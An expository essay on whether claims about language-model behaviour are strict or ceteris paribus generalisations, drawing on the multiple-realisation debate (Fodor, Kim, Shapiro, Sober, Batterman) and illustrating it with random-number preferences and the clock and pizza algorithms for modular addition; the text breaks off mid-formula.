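# Strict and ceteris paribus generalisations about the behaviour of language models across architectures

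## Strict and ceteris paribus generalisations about language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce text, a separate procedure picks one token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Researchers state many findings about these models in general terms, for example that larger models make fewer errors, or that a model that has learned a fact in one word order cannot produce it in the other. Such statements usually rest on tests of a few models but cover many more, including models that nobody has built yet.

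Philosophers of science have long distinguished *strict* generalisations, which hold without exception for everything they cover, from *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") generalisations, which have exceptions when other things are not equal. Whether a given claim about language models is strict or ceteris paribus is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one, because two networks can do the same task by quite different internal means and may not continue to behave alike.

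### How one model differs from another

The *architecture* of a network is the design that stays fixed during training, such as the number of layers and the way information moves between tokens. In a transformer, the most common architecture, the computation at each token can draw directly on every earlier token through a mechanism called attention. A state-space model instead stores information about earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. Training adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. The adjustments depend on the training data and the training objective, the score that training is meant to improve. For most language models, the objective is to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers then usually train the resulting *base* model further on instructions paired with good replies, which is called instruction tuning.

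The *random seed* is the starting value for the random numbers that fix a network's initial weights and, often, the order in which the training data arrives. Two runs that differ only in seed end with different weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, accordingly defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial parameters and its dataset. To help measure how much the seed matters, *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs of Pythia, a family of small models built for research, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) treats an architecture together with its training procedure as a probability distribution over possible networks, from which each seed is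 one draw. On that view, even a claim about "the 14-million-parameter Pythia" is about a population, of which researchers have trained ten members.

A language model also differs from the product that people chat with. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists what a commercial system may add to the network: hidden instructions placed before the user's text, filters on the output, web search, and hidden reasoning. Giving a model a calculator improves its arithmetic, so someone who tests only the finished product cannot tell whether correct arithmetic comes from the language model or from the software around it.

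### The general form of a claim

Most claims about the behaviour of language models fit one pattern:

> For every model in class C and every input in domain D, under conditions K, the model does B.

If the behaviour occurs only some of the time, the last clause becomes "the model does B at rate r". C, D and K together are the *scope* of the claim. Authors seldom state the scope in full. "Language models cannot do long multiplication" contains B and very little else, so a reader has to guess whether C includes models with a calculator and whether D stops at ten digits.

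One claim with a stated scope is that instruction-tuned models, when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, give 7 a higher probability than any other number. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tested 18 lines of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and computed the probability of each possible answer directly rather than counting replies. The number 7 had the highest probability in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format, so the claim is false as a universal generalisation but fairly good as a rough description.

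Each exception occurs with a particular model, input and set of conditions. To find the source of the exception, researchers change one of the three and see whether the expected behaviour returns.

Differences in behaviour may come from the model. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) put the same sort of request to six models, with 100 calls in each configuration and 75,600 in all, and found that the distribution of answers differed significantly between models. A single brand name may also cover several models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored very differently in March and June 2023, with gaps as large as 60%. A claim about "GPT-4" without a date therefore doesn't specify which version it covers.

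Inputs can also affect whether a generalisation holds. Coronado-Blázquez set the same task in seven languages, including English, and the answers varied with the language. Widening the numerical range has an even larger effect. Ansari found that once the range goes beyond 1 to 10, no more than 42 percent of the tuned combinations shared any one favourite number. Someone who looked only at small ranges might well have concluded that tuned models share their favourite numbers whatever the range.

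Conditions are the least visible source of exceptions. They include the wording around a request and the procedure that turns probabilities into text. The procedure's *temperature* setting makes the distribution flatter or more peaked before a token is drawn. Conditions also include details that few people would think to list. Ansari ran many of the models with identical weights, prompts and settings on two machines that differed in hardware, software and number format. The top answer changed in 140 of 3,715 comparisons, although only the arithmetic differed.

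Narrowing the scope of a generalisation far enough removes its exceptions. If C is restricted to the 28 combinations in which 7 came top, the claim has no exceptions, but it only records what Ansari saw and has no bearing on the next model. The interesting claims cover cases that nobody has checked. Claims that something is possible are much easier to support, since a single success is enough. Michaelov and colleagues accept even a commercial product of unknown design as an *existence proof* that some system can perform a task, but they deny that its performance supports conclusions about future behaviour or about other models. One success also refutes any strict claim that no system within the same scope can perform the task.

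### Strict claims, hedged claims and claims about rates

A strict generalisation holds for every case in its stated scope, so one genuine counterexample refutes it. Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, gives the usual contrast between fundamental physics and the fields of psychology and economics. Physicists look for fundamental laws that never fail, whereas psychologists and economists keep laws that sometimes fail in circumstances where a comparable failure would refute a law of physics. Similarly, most people do not think that penguins, or a bird with a broken wing, refute the everyday generalisation "Birds can fly".

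A strict claim can be very narrow, such as "This one network, given this one prompt on this machine, puts the number 17 first", while a claim about all language models may hold only ceteris paribus. A claim with conditions attached is still strict if somebody can write the conditions out in full, in which case they belong in K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) calls such provisos definite. The harder cases have an indefinite proviso, because the list of things that might go wrong has no end. For example, any finite list of what can stop a bird from flying will leave something out. The term "ceteris paribus generalisation" is most useful if it is kept for claims whose conditions are not all listed, though philosophers dispute whether such claims have any testable content.

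Strict generalisations can be true of language models even though the same prompt may produce a different reply each time, because a strict generalisation can be about a probability. Rupert points out that some fundamental laws of physics may be irreducibly probabilistic and still be strict, because the probability itself does not vary. For example, an atom that decays early is not an exception to a law that gives its chance of decaying.

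The same holds for a language model, where the probability can be checked directly. For a fixed prompt, fixed weights and fixed settings, the network defines one distribution over possible continuations. Ansari asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for a number between 1 and 30 at temperature 0.7, and calculated that a valid reply, meaning a bare number in that range, would be 15 with probability 0.579. Ansari then sampled 5,000 replies to check the calculation. About 720 were valid, and 15 made up 0.587 of those, a difference well within what chance would produce. About two in five of the valid replies were numbers other than 15. These are not exceptions to the claim that when this model gives a valid reply to this prompt at these settings, it gives 15 with probability 0.579. An exception would be a case within the claim's scope where the *probability* was different, which could happen if the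 scope included other models or other machines.

A single reply other than 15 refutes the strict claim "the model always answers 15" but not the probabilistic claim "the model answers 15 more often than anything else". Probabilistic claims are also subject to sampling error. With 100 replies, an estimated rate of one half has an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way, so two models may look alike when their true rates differ, or look different when their true rates are the same. Some reported exceptions to claims about rates could be due to sampling error alone.

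### Two readings of "other things being equal"

The phrase "ceteris paribus" covers two ideas, which the philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguished in 2002. On the *comparative* reading, an increase in one quantity leads to an increase in another, provided that everything else stays the same apart from what the first quantity itself influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that a higher blood alcohol level makes a driver more likely to have an accident. This claim compares drivers who are alike in other respects, so it can be true even though some sober drivers have accidents and drunk drivers often get home safely.

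One comparative claim about language models is that, other things being equal, instruction tuning makes a model's choice among arbitrary numbers less even. Ansari compared 15 base models with their tuned counterparts by measuring each model's *total variation distance* from an even spread, which is half the sum of the gaps between each number's probability and an equal share. The distance is 0 for a perfectly even spread and at most 29/30, or about 0.967, for 30 numbers. It rose in all 15 pairs. In gemma-3-4b, it went from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after, when practically all of the probability was on the number 17.

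Fifteen out of fifteen is impressive, but the pairs are not fully independent, since some share a developer and a training lineage. Other things were also not quite equal, because the base models, which have no chat format, saw two worked examples before the question, while the tuned models saw the chat format with the beginning of the answer already supplied. The result also depends a good deal on how one describes the behaviour. "Tuning makes the choice less even" held in every pair, but the probability of the number 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, because tuning concentrates the distribution in different places in different models. The best-known comparative claims in the field are scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of its training data.

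On the *exclusive* reading, one thing leads to another provided that interfering factors are absent, not merely constant. Planets move in ellipses ceteris paribus in this sense, because a second massive body near the planet would distort the ellipse even if its pull were constant.

One ceteris paribus generalisation about language models is that a tuned model told to reply with only a number will begin its reply with that number, provided nothing interferes. In its default configuration, Qwen3-0.6B instead begins with a marker that opens a stretch of written reasoning. The probability that this marker comes first is 0.99965, while the probability that a bare number does is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Keeping the reasoning switched on in every test would hold it constant but would not remove the interference, so Ansari had to switch it off.

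Adding "with reasoning switched off" to K does not make the claim strict. When Ansari supplied the word "Answer:" at the start of its reply, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave bare numbers a total probability below one in ten thousand at every range tested, although the same technique worked well enough on many other models. Knowing about Qwen3's reasoning would not have led anyone to expect this. As long as such unexpected exceptions keep turning up, the proviso stays indefinite and the claim holds only ceteris paribus.

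Many claims are both comparative and exclusive. The claim that heating a gas increases its volume is comparative because it holds pressure constant, and exclusive because it applies only if the gas is close to ideal. Ansari's finding about tuning has the same structure, because it covers only pairs in which both the base and the tuned model gave usable answers.

### Same function, different mechanism

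Claims about behaviour typically sort systems into *functional categories*, such as "recalls a name from earlier in the text", "adds two numbers" and "refuses a harmful request". A system belongs to a functional category because of the job it performs, however it is built. A mechanism that performs the job is a *realiser* of the category. When relevantly different mechanisms perform the same job, the category is *multiply realised*.

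The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro use watches to illustrate multiple realisation in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). One watch uses gears and hands and another uses a circuit and a digital display, but both are watches because they keep time. Polger and Shapiro add that two things count as different realisers only if they differ in *how* they do the job. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length keep time in the same way, so their difference is mere variation within one kind. This restriction matters for neural networks, where no two sets of trained weights are identical.

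Applying this to language models takes some judgement. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed several seeds of the smallest Pythia model as it learned to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. Performance developed similarly in every seed, but the attention heads that mattered most (small units in a transformer that move information between tokens) sat in different layers. It is not obvious whether these count as different realisers. Trott observes that a head's place within a layer is arbitrary in the standard transformer, so that difference at least resembles the longer minute hand. A change of layer is less clear-cut, since it alters which computations come before and after the head. Trott suggests comparing mechanisms on several counts separately, so that two networks may match on some and differ on others. These include what a component does, where it sits, when it appears in training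 and how it connects to other components.

Philosophers first used multiple realisation in arguments about minds and brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim drew very different lessons from it for sciences such as psychology.

### Tools for looking inside a network

To find out whether two models share a mechanism, researchers have to examine their *activations*, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a task. In an induction circuit, for example, one attention head records which token came before each token, and another uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. A *direction* is a line in the space of activations along which a network encodes some property,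 so that an activation's position along the line represents how much of the property is present.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses that information. In *ablation*, they remove a component or set its output to zero and see what the model can no longer do. If the model fails at addition but can still do everything else, the component was probably needed for addition. A negative result is harder to interpret, because other components may make up for the loss.

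An *interchange intervention* tests a more specific hypothesis about what an activation causes. Suppose a researcher believes that an activation carries the first number in a sum. The researcher runs the model on 3 + 4 and on 5 + 4, then copies that activation from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the answer to 3 + 4 should change from 7 to 9. Any other answer, including 7, counts against the hypothesis.

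All of these methods need access to the network's internals. Commercial systems that return only text do not provide this access, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that research on internal mechanisms cannot use them at all. Outside researchers' direct evidence about mechanisms therefore comes from models with downloadable weights, even when a claim's class C is "language models" without qualification.

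## The philosophical argument that different mechanisms bring exceptions

Philosophers were debating whether different mechanisms can obey the same laws long before anyone could look inside a neural network, using pains, coins and minerals as examples. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) traces the debate to a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam, who pointed out that octopuses feel pain even though their brains differ from those of mammals. If one mental state can have many physical bases, psychologists cannot expect to find a single brain state behind each state they study. Jerry Fodor later argued that these differences in physical basis lead to exceptions in psychological laws.

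### Fodor: exceptions without broken laws

The *special sciences* are all the sciences other than basic physics. Everything that psychologists or economists describe is also a physical event, and the laws of physics presumably have no exceptions. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) tries to explain how the laws of psychology and economics can still have exceptions.

The view that each kind of event in a special science matches exactly one physical kind has difficulty explaining exceptions. Suppose that, according to some law of psychology, S₁ events bring about S₂ events, and that the S₁ events are exactly the P₁ events of physics and the S₂ events are exactly the P₂ events. If P₁ events bring about P₂ events without exception, then S₁ events must bring about S₂ events without exception too. But psychological generalisations do have exceptions, for instance when someone determined to stay awake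 falls asleep.

Fodor's solution was to give up the exact match. His main example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over dollar bills or strings of shell beads, or by signing cheques. A physical description of every such exchange would be what Fodor called "wildly disjunctive", meaning a long list of alternatives joined by "or" with nothing physical in common. This does not trouble economists, because they are not interested in what monetary exchanges have in common physically.

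Fodor's account of exceptions can be set out in six steps:

1. A law of a special science connects two kinds: S₁ events bring about S₂ events.
2. Every S₁ event is a physical event of one of the kinds P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, which are the realisers of S₁. S₂ has its own list of realisers.
3. Strict physical laws lead from some realisers of S₁ to realisers of S₂. Events with those realisers conform to the higher-level law.
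4. S₁ has another realiser, P′, from which no physical law leads to any realiser of S₂.
5. An S₁ event that happens to be a P′ event is therefore an exception to the higher-level law, although no physical law has failed.
6. Nobody can explain the exception in terms of S₁ and S₂ alone, since a P′ event is as much an S₁ event as any other. The explanation has to mention P′.

One example is the generalisation that a shopkeeper who receives payment in the morning can spend the money in the afternoon. It holds for coins and banknotes but fails for cheques, which take days to clear. The word "payment" covers all three, so an explanation of the exception has to mention how banks process cheques.

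Economists could remove such exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind. Fodor thought this was not worth doing, because they would no longer have any generalisations about money. In his view, scientists instead keep the broad category, accept the exceptions and leave a lower-level science to explain them.

Fodor's reasoning is valid, and it shows that strict laws at one level are compatible with exceptions at a higher one. It does not show that multiple realisation always produces exceptions, because that depends on whether a realiser like P′ actually exists in each case. For example, two pocket calculators with quite different circuits may both add every pair of eight-digit numbers correctly, in which case the generalisation "these calculators can add eight-digit numbers" is strict.

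Exceptions also occur where there is only one mechanism. A calculator with a failing battery may give wrong answers that an identical calculator with a fresh battery does not. Fodor's scheme covers this case only because any physical state can count as a realiser, so a calculator with a failing battery is a different realiser from one with a fresh battery. If realisers are that fine-grained, every exception can be attributed to a difference in realiser, and the claim that differing mechanisms cause exceptions can never turn out false. Testing the claim requires identifying the mechanisms independently of where they fail and then checking whether the failures vary with the mechanism.

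### Kim: jade and projectibility

Kim accepted that mental states have many realisers but thought that Fodor had not dealt with the consequences. His argument starts with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Real jade comes in several colours, but suppose that geologists have examined millions of samples and found them all green. They would consider "Jade is green" very well supported. If they then learned from their records that every sample was jadeite, the samples would still all be green jade, but they would provide no evidence about the colour of nephrite.

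Kim argued that jade is not *projectible*, meaning that observed samples of jade are not good evidence about unobserved ones. "Jade is green" may well be true, but it only combines "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green", and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

He supported the diagnosis by showing what would follow if any two categories joined by "or" were projectible. Every black raven is also a black member of the category "raven or swan". If that category were projectible, black ravens would support the claim that all ravens and swans are black, and therefore that all swans are black, even if no one had observed a swan.

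A category that can be described with an "or" may still support generalisations. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet green African emeralds are good evidence that emeralds elsewhere are green, because emeralds are alike in the relevant respects. Kim objected only to categories whose members lack such similarity.

He argued that pain may be such a category. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. Suppose also that Martians feel pain but have a very different physical make-up. The law holds for humans because of how their brains are wired. Martian brains are wired differently, so the human evidence alone gives no reason to expect such pains to make Martians anxious.

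Kim also argued more directly from two principles. Scientists group things into kinds according to what those things can cause, and a particular pain can cause exactly what its physical realiser can cause. If the realisers of pain differ in what they can cause, then so do pains, and pain is not a single scientific kind. Psychology would then split into a human psychology, a reptilian psychology and so on, each with its own physiological explanation. Kim thought that a human psychology is possible only because human brains happen to be sufficiently alike. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes him as having reversed the argument, since Fodor had used multiple realisation to defend psychology as an independent science.

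Fodor and Kim could agree about every physical fact and still disagree about what to infer from a sample. After seeing a law hold for several realisers, Fodor would expect it to hold for others, with some exceptions. Kim would form no expectation about whether it holds for a new realiser until someone had examined that realiser or shown that it resembles the old ones.

Kim's warning is sound when all the evidence comes from one realiser, and a larger sample of the same realiser does not help. His step from different structures to different behaviour is less secure, because things that differ in structure may still behave alike in a particular respect. Jadeite and nephrite have different molecular structures, but both sink in water because both are denser than water. Someone who had tested only jadeite and knew why it sank could predict that nephrite sinks too from its density alone. So the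 same category can be projectible for one property and not for another. The argument from causes has the same gap, because two realisers can differ in much of what they cause and still share the effects that a given law covers.

Kim acknowledged in a note that functionalism further complicates the argument. *Functionalists* hold that a state is pain because of its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. On some versions of this view, a Martian and a human can share a mental state only if the same psychological theory is true of both. If causing anxiety is part of what defines pain, a Martian state that never leads to anxiety is not pain. Martians then cannot be exceptions to the law, but a law that avoids exceptions by definition tells psychologists very little.

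### Shapiro: the corkscrew dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro's *Multiple Realizations* (2000) turns this difficulty into a general dilemma, with corkscrews as the main example. A waiter's corkscrew has a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle, while a winged corkscrew has two levers that move a toothed rack. These are different ways to pull a cork, whereas a steel winged corkscrew and an aluminium one differ only in material and pull it the same way.

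Shapiro argues that two supposed realisers are a case of multiple realisation only if they differ in the properties that matter to how they do the job. But if they differ in this way, they are different kinds of thing, and there may be hardly any laws that are true of both apart from trivial ones. For example, "corkscrews remove corks" is true of two corkscrews with different mechanisms, but anyone who knows the word "corkscrew" already knows that.

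The dilemma is a useful check on claims of multiple realisation because it requires an account of how two systems do the job differently, not just a list of their differences. It is less convincing as an argument that different mechanisms share only trivial laws. Shapiro gave reasons to expect this in many cases, but nothing guarantees it. Sober (1999) points out in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* that evolutionary biologists routinely use well-confirmed models of multiply realised properties. For example, their models of how altruism evolves refer to fitness, and what makes a bacterium fit has little physically in common with what makes an oak tree fit. The conclusions of these models are far from trivial, and a catalogue of the physical bases of altruism would be less general.

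### Fodor's later reply

Fodor (1997), in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years*, denied that pain is like jade. "Jade" is just a shared name for two minerals. The list of possible realisers of pain is open-ended, and the role they play unites them. Psychologists find out whether such a category is projectible by doing psychology, without first having to find a physical similarity among its members.

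Sober describes another of Fodor's arguments, about which hypotheses scientists should accept. Suppose A₁, A₂ and A₃ all lead to Q. A cautious scientist concludes only that anything with A₁, A₂ or A₃ will have Q, while a bolder one concludes that all three realise some property P, and that P leads to Q. The bolder conclusion is stronger, and it also covers any realisers of P that nobody has examined. Fodor held that scientists should prefer the strongest claim compatible with their evidence, other things being equal. Sober objected that anyone can make a hypothesis stronger by adding an irrelevant claim to it. Fodor knew of this problem and thought a more careful version of the rule would avoid it, but Sober doubted this.

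Fodor was right that physical variety doesn't by itself make a category unprojectible. But preferring strong claims doesn't assure us that the next realiser will behave like the last three, which was Kim's worry. Fodor also didn't explain why very different mechanisms should ever behave alike, though he raised the puzzle himself by asking "why is there anything except physics?" Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, observes that Fodor wavers between an epistemological and a metaphysical understanding of why the special sciences are autonomous. Roughly, on the first, people need psychology because they cannot follow all the physics, while on the second, psychological laws would be independent even for someone who could.

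### Sober: rates as weighted averages

Sober rejected Fodor's claim that a law with many realisers cannot have a lower-level explanation. If every realiser of P leads to some realiser of Q, and scientists know all the realisers, they can deduce that P leads to Q. Fodor objected that this deduction relies on statements that join alternatives with "or", which he did not consider laws. Sober replied that "water boils above 100 °C" also covers many alternatives (101 °C, 102 °C and so on) and is still a law. The same sort of deduction would reveal a law's exceptions, since anyone who knew what every realiser of P does would also know which ones fail to produce Q.

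His treatment of probabilities is more important for claims about how often something happens. Suppose that P has just two realisers, A₁ and A₂. Then the probability of Q given P is a weighted average:

> Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P)

The weights, Pr(A₁ | P) and Pr(A₂ | P), are the proportions of P cases with each realiser. In Sober's example, all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, and one is more dangerous than the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that cancer develops in 30 percent of the people who inhale A₁ and 10 percent of those who inhale A₂. If 80 percent of smokers inhale A₁, the overall rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percent. If tobacco companies change their blends so that only 20 percent of smokers inhale A₁, the rate falls to 14 percent, although neither carcinogen has become safer.

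A researcher who had measured 26 percent and called it the cancer rate of smokers would then face an apparent exception, although the claims about the two carcinogens would still hold exactly. Sober therefore doubts that a probability attached to a multiply realised property can be a law, if laws have to stay the same over time. The mixture does not matter if both realisers produce Q at the same rate, because the average is then that rate whatever the weights, and a strict probabilistic law can cover both.

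A claim about smoking is more general than a claim about carcinogens, but less detailed. If both are true, Sober thinks which one to offer as an explanation is a matter of taste, and he did not conclude that scientists should always work at the lower level. But a doctor estimating one particular smoker's risk does better to know the carcinogen.

### Batterman: why the details may not matter

In *Multiple Realizability and Universality*, Robert Batterman (2000) discussed a case in which physicists can explain why very different materials behave alike. As a liquid and its vapour approach a certain critical temperature in a sealed container, the difference between their densities shrinks to zero. So does a magnet's magnetisation as the magnet approaches its own critical temperature. Close to the critical temperature T_c, both quantities are proportional to (T_c − T)^β. The exponent β is about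 0.33 for ordinary fluids and for certain magnets, although the forces between a fluid's molecules differ greatly from those between a magnet's atoms. Physicists call this agreement *universality*.

They explain it with a method called renormalisation. They replace the description of a system with a coarser one that treats each small block of particles as a single unit, work out how strongly the blocks affect one another, and repeat. Most of the differences between a fluid and a magnet shrink with each repetition, until the two systems have the same description. A few features persist, notably the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the system, so the standard model of a magnet in two dimensions has a different exponent, 1/8. The theory therefore explains the agreement and also indicates which systems will depart from it.

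Batterman's example disproves the general claim that things with different microstructures cannot share a non-trivial law. It also answers Kim's question about how evidence from one realiser can bear on another, because a physicist who knows why the details do not matter can tell whether a new material belongs to the same group. But very few sciences have anything like renormalisation. A psychologist who finds that three different mechanisms produce the same behaviour usually has no theory of which differences are irrelevant, so the three mechanisms provide much weaker evidence about a fourth.

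### Whether "other things being equal" makes a law empty

Fodor accepted that the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. Critics object that adding the proviso "other things being equal" may leave a law with no content. The philosopher Marc Lange put the problem as a dilemma in 1993. The statement that Fs are Gs is false without the proviso, but with it the statement seems to mean only that Fs are Gs except when they are not, which no observation could contradict.

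John Earman and John Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, concluded that hedged statements are not laws. If scientists can write out the conditions, the hedge is unnecessary, and if they cannot, nobody knows what the statement predicts. Earman and Roberts thought the special sciences could still make definite claims that need no proviso. Social scientists, for example, can report that in a stated population one variable is correlated with another in every subgroup whose members are alike in certain listed respects.

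Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey's *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995) proposed a way to tell legitimate hedges from empty ones. For a hedged generalisation that Fs are G, their central condition is that whenever an F is not G, some *independent* factor explains why, meaning a factor that also explains something other than the failure. For instance, if a heated gas does not push up a piston because the cylinder leaks, the leak also explains the hissing noise. Someone who blames "interference" but can't point to any other effect of it has not met the condition.

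Earman and Roberts replied with a counterexample, the absurd law that, ceteris paribus, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball does not conduct, but its molecular structure explains why not, along with many other things about wood. The absurd law therefore meets Pietroski and Rey's condition. The condition is too weak to identify genuine laws, but it remains a reasonable minimum for excusing an exception.

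Lange's own answer to the dilemma, in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002), was that scientists can know what a proviso covers without being able to list everything it covers. People trained in a field largely agree about which factors excuse a failed prediction, and this shared understanding gives the proviso its content. He also argued that a field's laws only have to hold under the hypothetical changes that concern that field. For example, the ecological law that larger islands have more species, ceteris paribus, would still hold if matter were continuous rather than made of atoms. Lange's defence works best for established sciences, because researchers in a young field still disagree about what counts as interference, which leaves the proviso with less content.

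Michael Strevens argued in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* (2012) that somebody who says that Fs are Gs ceteris paribus is talking about a particular mechanism by which F leads to G, and means that F leads to G when the conditions for that mechanism are in place. Scientists can make such a claim before they know what the mechanism is or what conditions it needs, much as people could talk about water before they knew its chemical composition. Later research can then show that the original claim did not cover an apparent exception.

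This is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but if the hedge refers to the mechanism at work in the cases studied so far, a system with a different mechanism neither supports nor refutes the claim. One sentence about "pain" would then express separate claims about humans and Martians, which is close to Kim's conclusion. To make a single claim about both, a scientist would need to describe the mechanism abstractly enough that the description fits both.

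James Woodward (2003), in *Making Things Happen*, avoided the argument about what counts as a law by asking how *invariant* a generalisation is, that is, over what range of interventions it holds. An intervention on X changes X in such a way that any resulting change in Y must come through X. For example, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the extension. An experimenter can pull the spring to many different lengths and the relation will hold until the spring deforms. The relation has a definite range within which the experimenter can use it to predict the result of each pull, even though it is not a strict law about springs.

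Invariance comes in degrees, so a generalisation that holds under more kinds of change is better than one that holds under fewer, even if both eventually break down. For prediction and control, knowing how invariant a generalisation is is often more informative than knowing whether it is strict or ceteris paribus. But this does not remove Kim's problem. Experiments on a steel spring establish the range of conditions under which a generalisation holds for that spring, and the range for a rubber band may be quite different. Somebody has to test the rubber band too, or explain why the material makes no difference.

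### What mechanisms can tell researchers about function

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, apply the debate to neural networks. They distinguish two kinds of independence that a science such as psychology might have. *Ontological autonomy* means that its categories are not identical with any categories of neuroscience or physics. *Methodological autonomy* means that researchers can and must study the mind without studying how the brain, or a network, implements it. They hold that multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy, given some plausible premises, but not methodological autonomy.

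McGrath and Russin illustrate the difference with chess. People can play it with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so a piece is a pawn because of its starting position and legal moves. A person who already knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the physical pieces. But someone working out the rules by watching a game would find it very helpful that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape. This clue is useful when it is present, even though a game with coconuts would lack it. They compare cognitive scientists to this observer.

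McGrath and Russin find the same mistake in two papers with opposite conclusions. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks at best implement the symbolic processes that psychologists already study, so psychologists can ignore the networks. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscience has clearly helped psychologists, so mental states are not multiply realised. Both arguments depend on the assumption that if a function has many realisers, studying any one of them is irrelevant to the function. McGrath and Russin reject this assumption. They think that whether a given network is informative depends on whether researchers can interpret its workings in functional terms.

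If mechanisms can be informative in this way, researchers can use them to find out whether Fodor's account of exceptions applies to a particular claim about language models. They need to answer three questions:

- **Do the realisers differ?** By Shapiro's standard, different weights are not enough. If the networks work in the same way, the cause of an exception has to lie elsewhere, for instance in the input or the test conditions.
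- **Do they fail in different places?** Fodor's account requires a realiser that fails where another succeeds, and Sober's average shifts with the mixture only if the realisers have different rates. Researchers should identify the mechanisms before they look at the errors, since otherwise they can always find some internal difference to blame. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which they alter the mechanism and the errors change as predicted.
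- **Does a coarser description reunite them?** Two networks may use different algorithms that are both versions of a more general one, or the shared training objective may force them to agree whatever algorithm they use. A description of this kind would play the part that renormalisation plays for fluids and magnets, provided that it also predicts what an untested network will do. If all it says is that both networks perform the task, it is as trivial as "corkscrews remove corks".

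Two networks might use different algorithms and make no errors on the inputs in scope, in which case the generalisation about them is strict even though its category is multiply realised. They might also share an algorithm but differ in their errors because one has learned it less accurately. Multiple realisation explains the exceptions only if the networks' mechanisms differ and their errors vary with that difference.

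## Modular addition: several algorithms for one task

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, so 6 + 8 = 2 (mod 12). In general, the sum of a and b modulo n is the remainder when a + b is divided by n.

Researchers have trained thousands of small networks on this task and, for many of them, have worked out in detail how they perform it. These networks are not language models, because they are not trained on ordinary text, but many are transformers with only a few layers. With n = 59, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, so a researcher can test a network on all of them. If every answer is right, "this network adds correctly modulo 59" is a strict generalisation, established without extrapolation. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether two networks that pass this test compute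 their answers in the same way.

### The clock and the pizza

The debate has centred on two algorithms that both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°.

The *clock* algorithm adds the angles. 240° + 180° = 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and the number at 60° is 2. A network holds each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, and it can add angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

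> cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
>
> sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8 and 6, the coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), and the identities give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The clock therefore has to multiply quantities that depend on one input by quantities that depend on the other.

The *pizza* algorithm avoids this multiplication by averaging the two points, which gives (−0.75, −0.43). This midpoint is 0.87 from the centre, at an angle of 210°, which is half of 420°. Doubling the angle gives 420° again, which corresponds to 2. Doubling also works when the midpoint falls on the far side of the centre. For 11 and 1, at 330° and 30°, half the sum is 180° but the midpoint is at 0°. Doubling either angle gives a whole number of turns, so the answer is 0 in both cases. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has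 to find the right line, or equivalently the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with some pairs of numbers that the clock algorithm handles. The numbers 0 and 6 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The midpoints for 1 and 7 and for 2 and 8 are also at the centre, so the average doesn't distinguish these three pairs, although their sums are 6, 8 and 10. The clock algorithm adds the angles, so 0 and 6 give 0° + 180° = 180°, the position of 6.

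To answer, a network gives every candidate c a score, called a logit, and chooses the candidate with the highest score. Suppose that the numbers go k times round the circle, so that a lies at an angle of 2πka/n (in radians). The number k is the *frequency*. The idealised scores are:

> Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)
>
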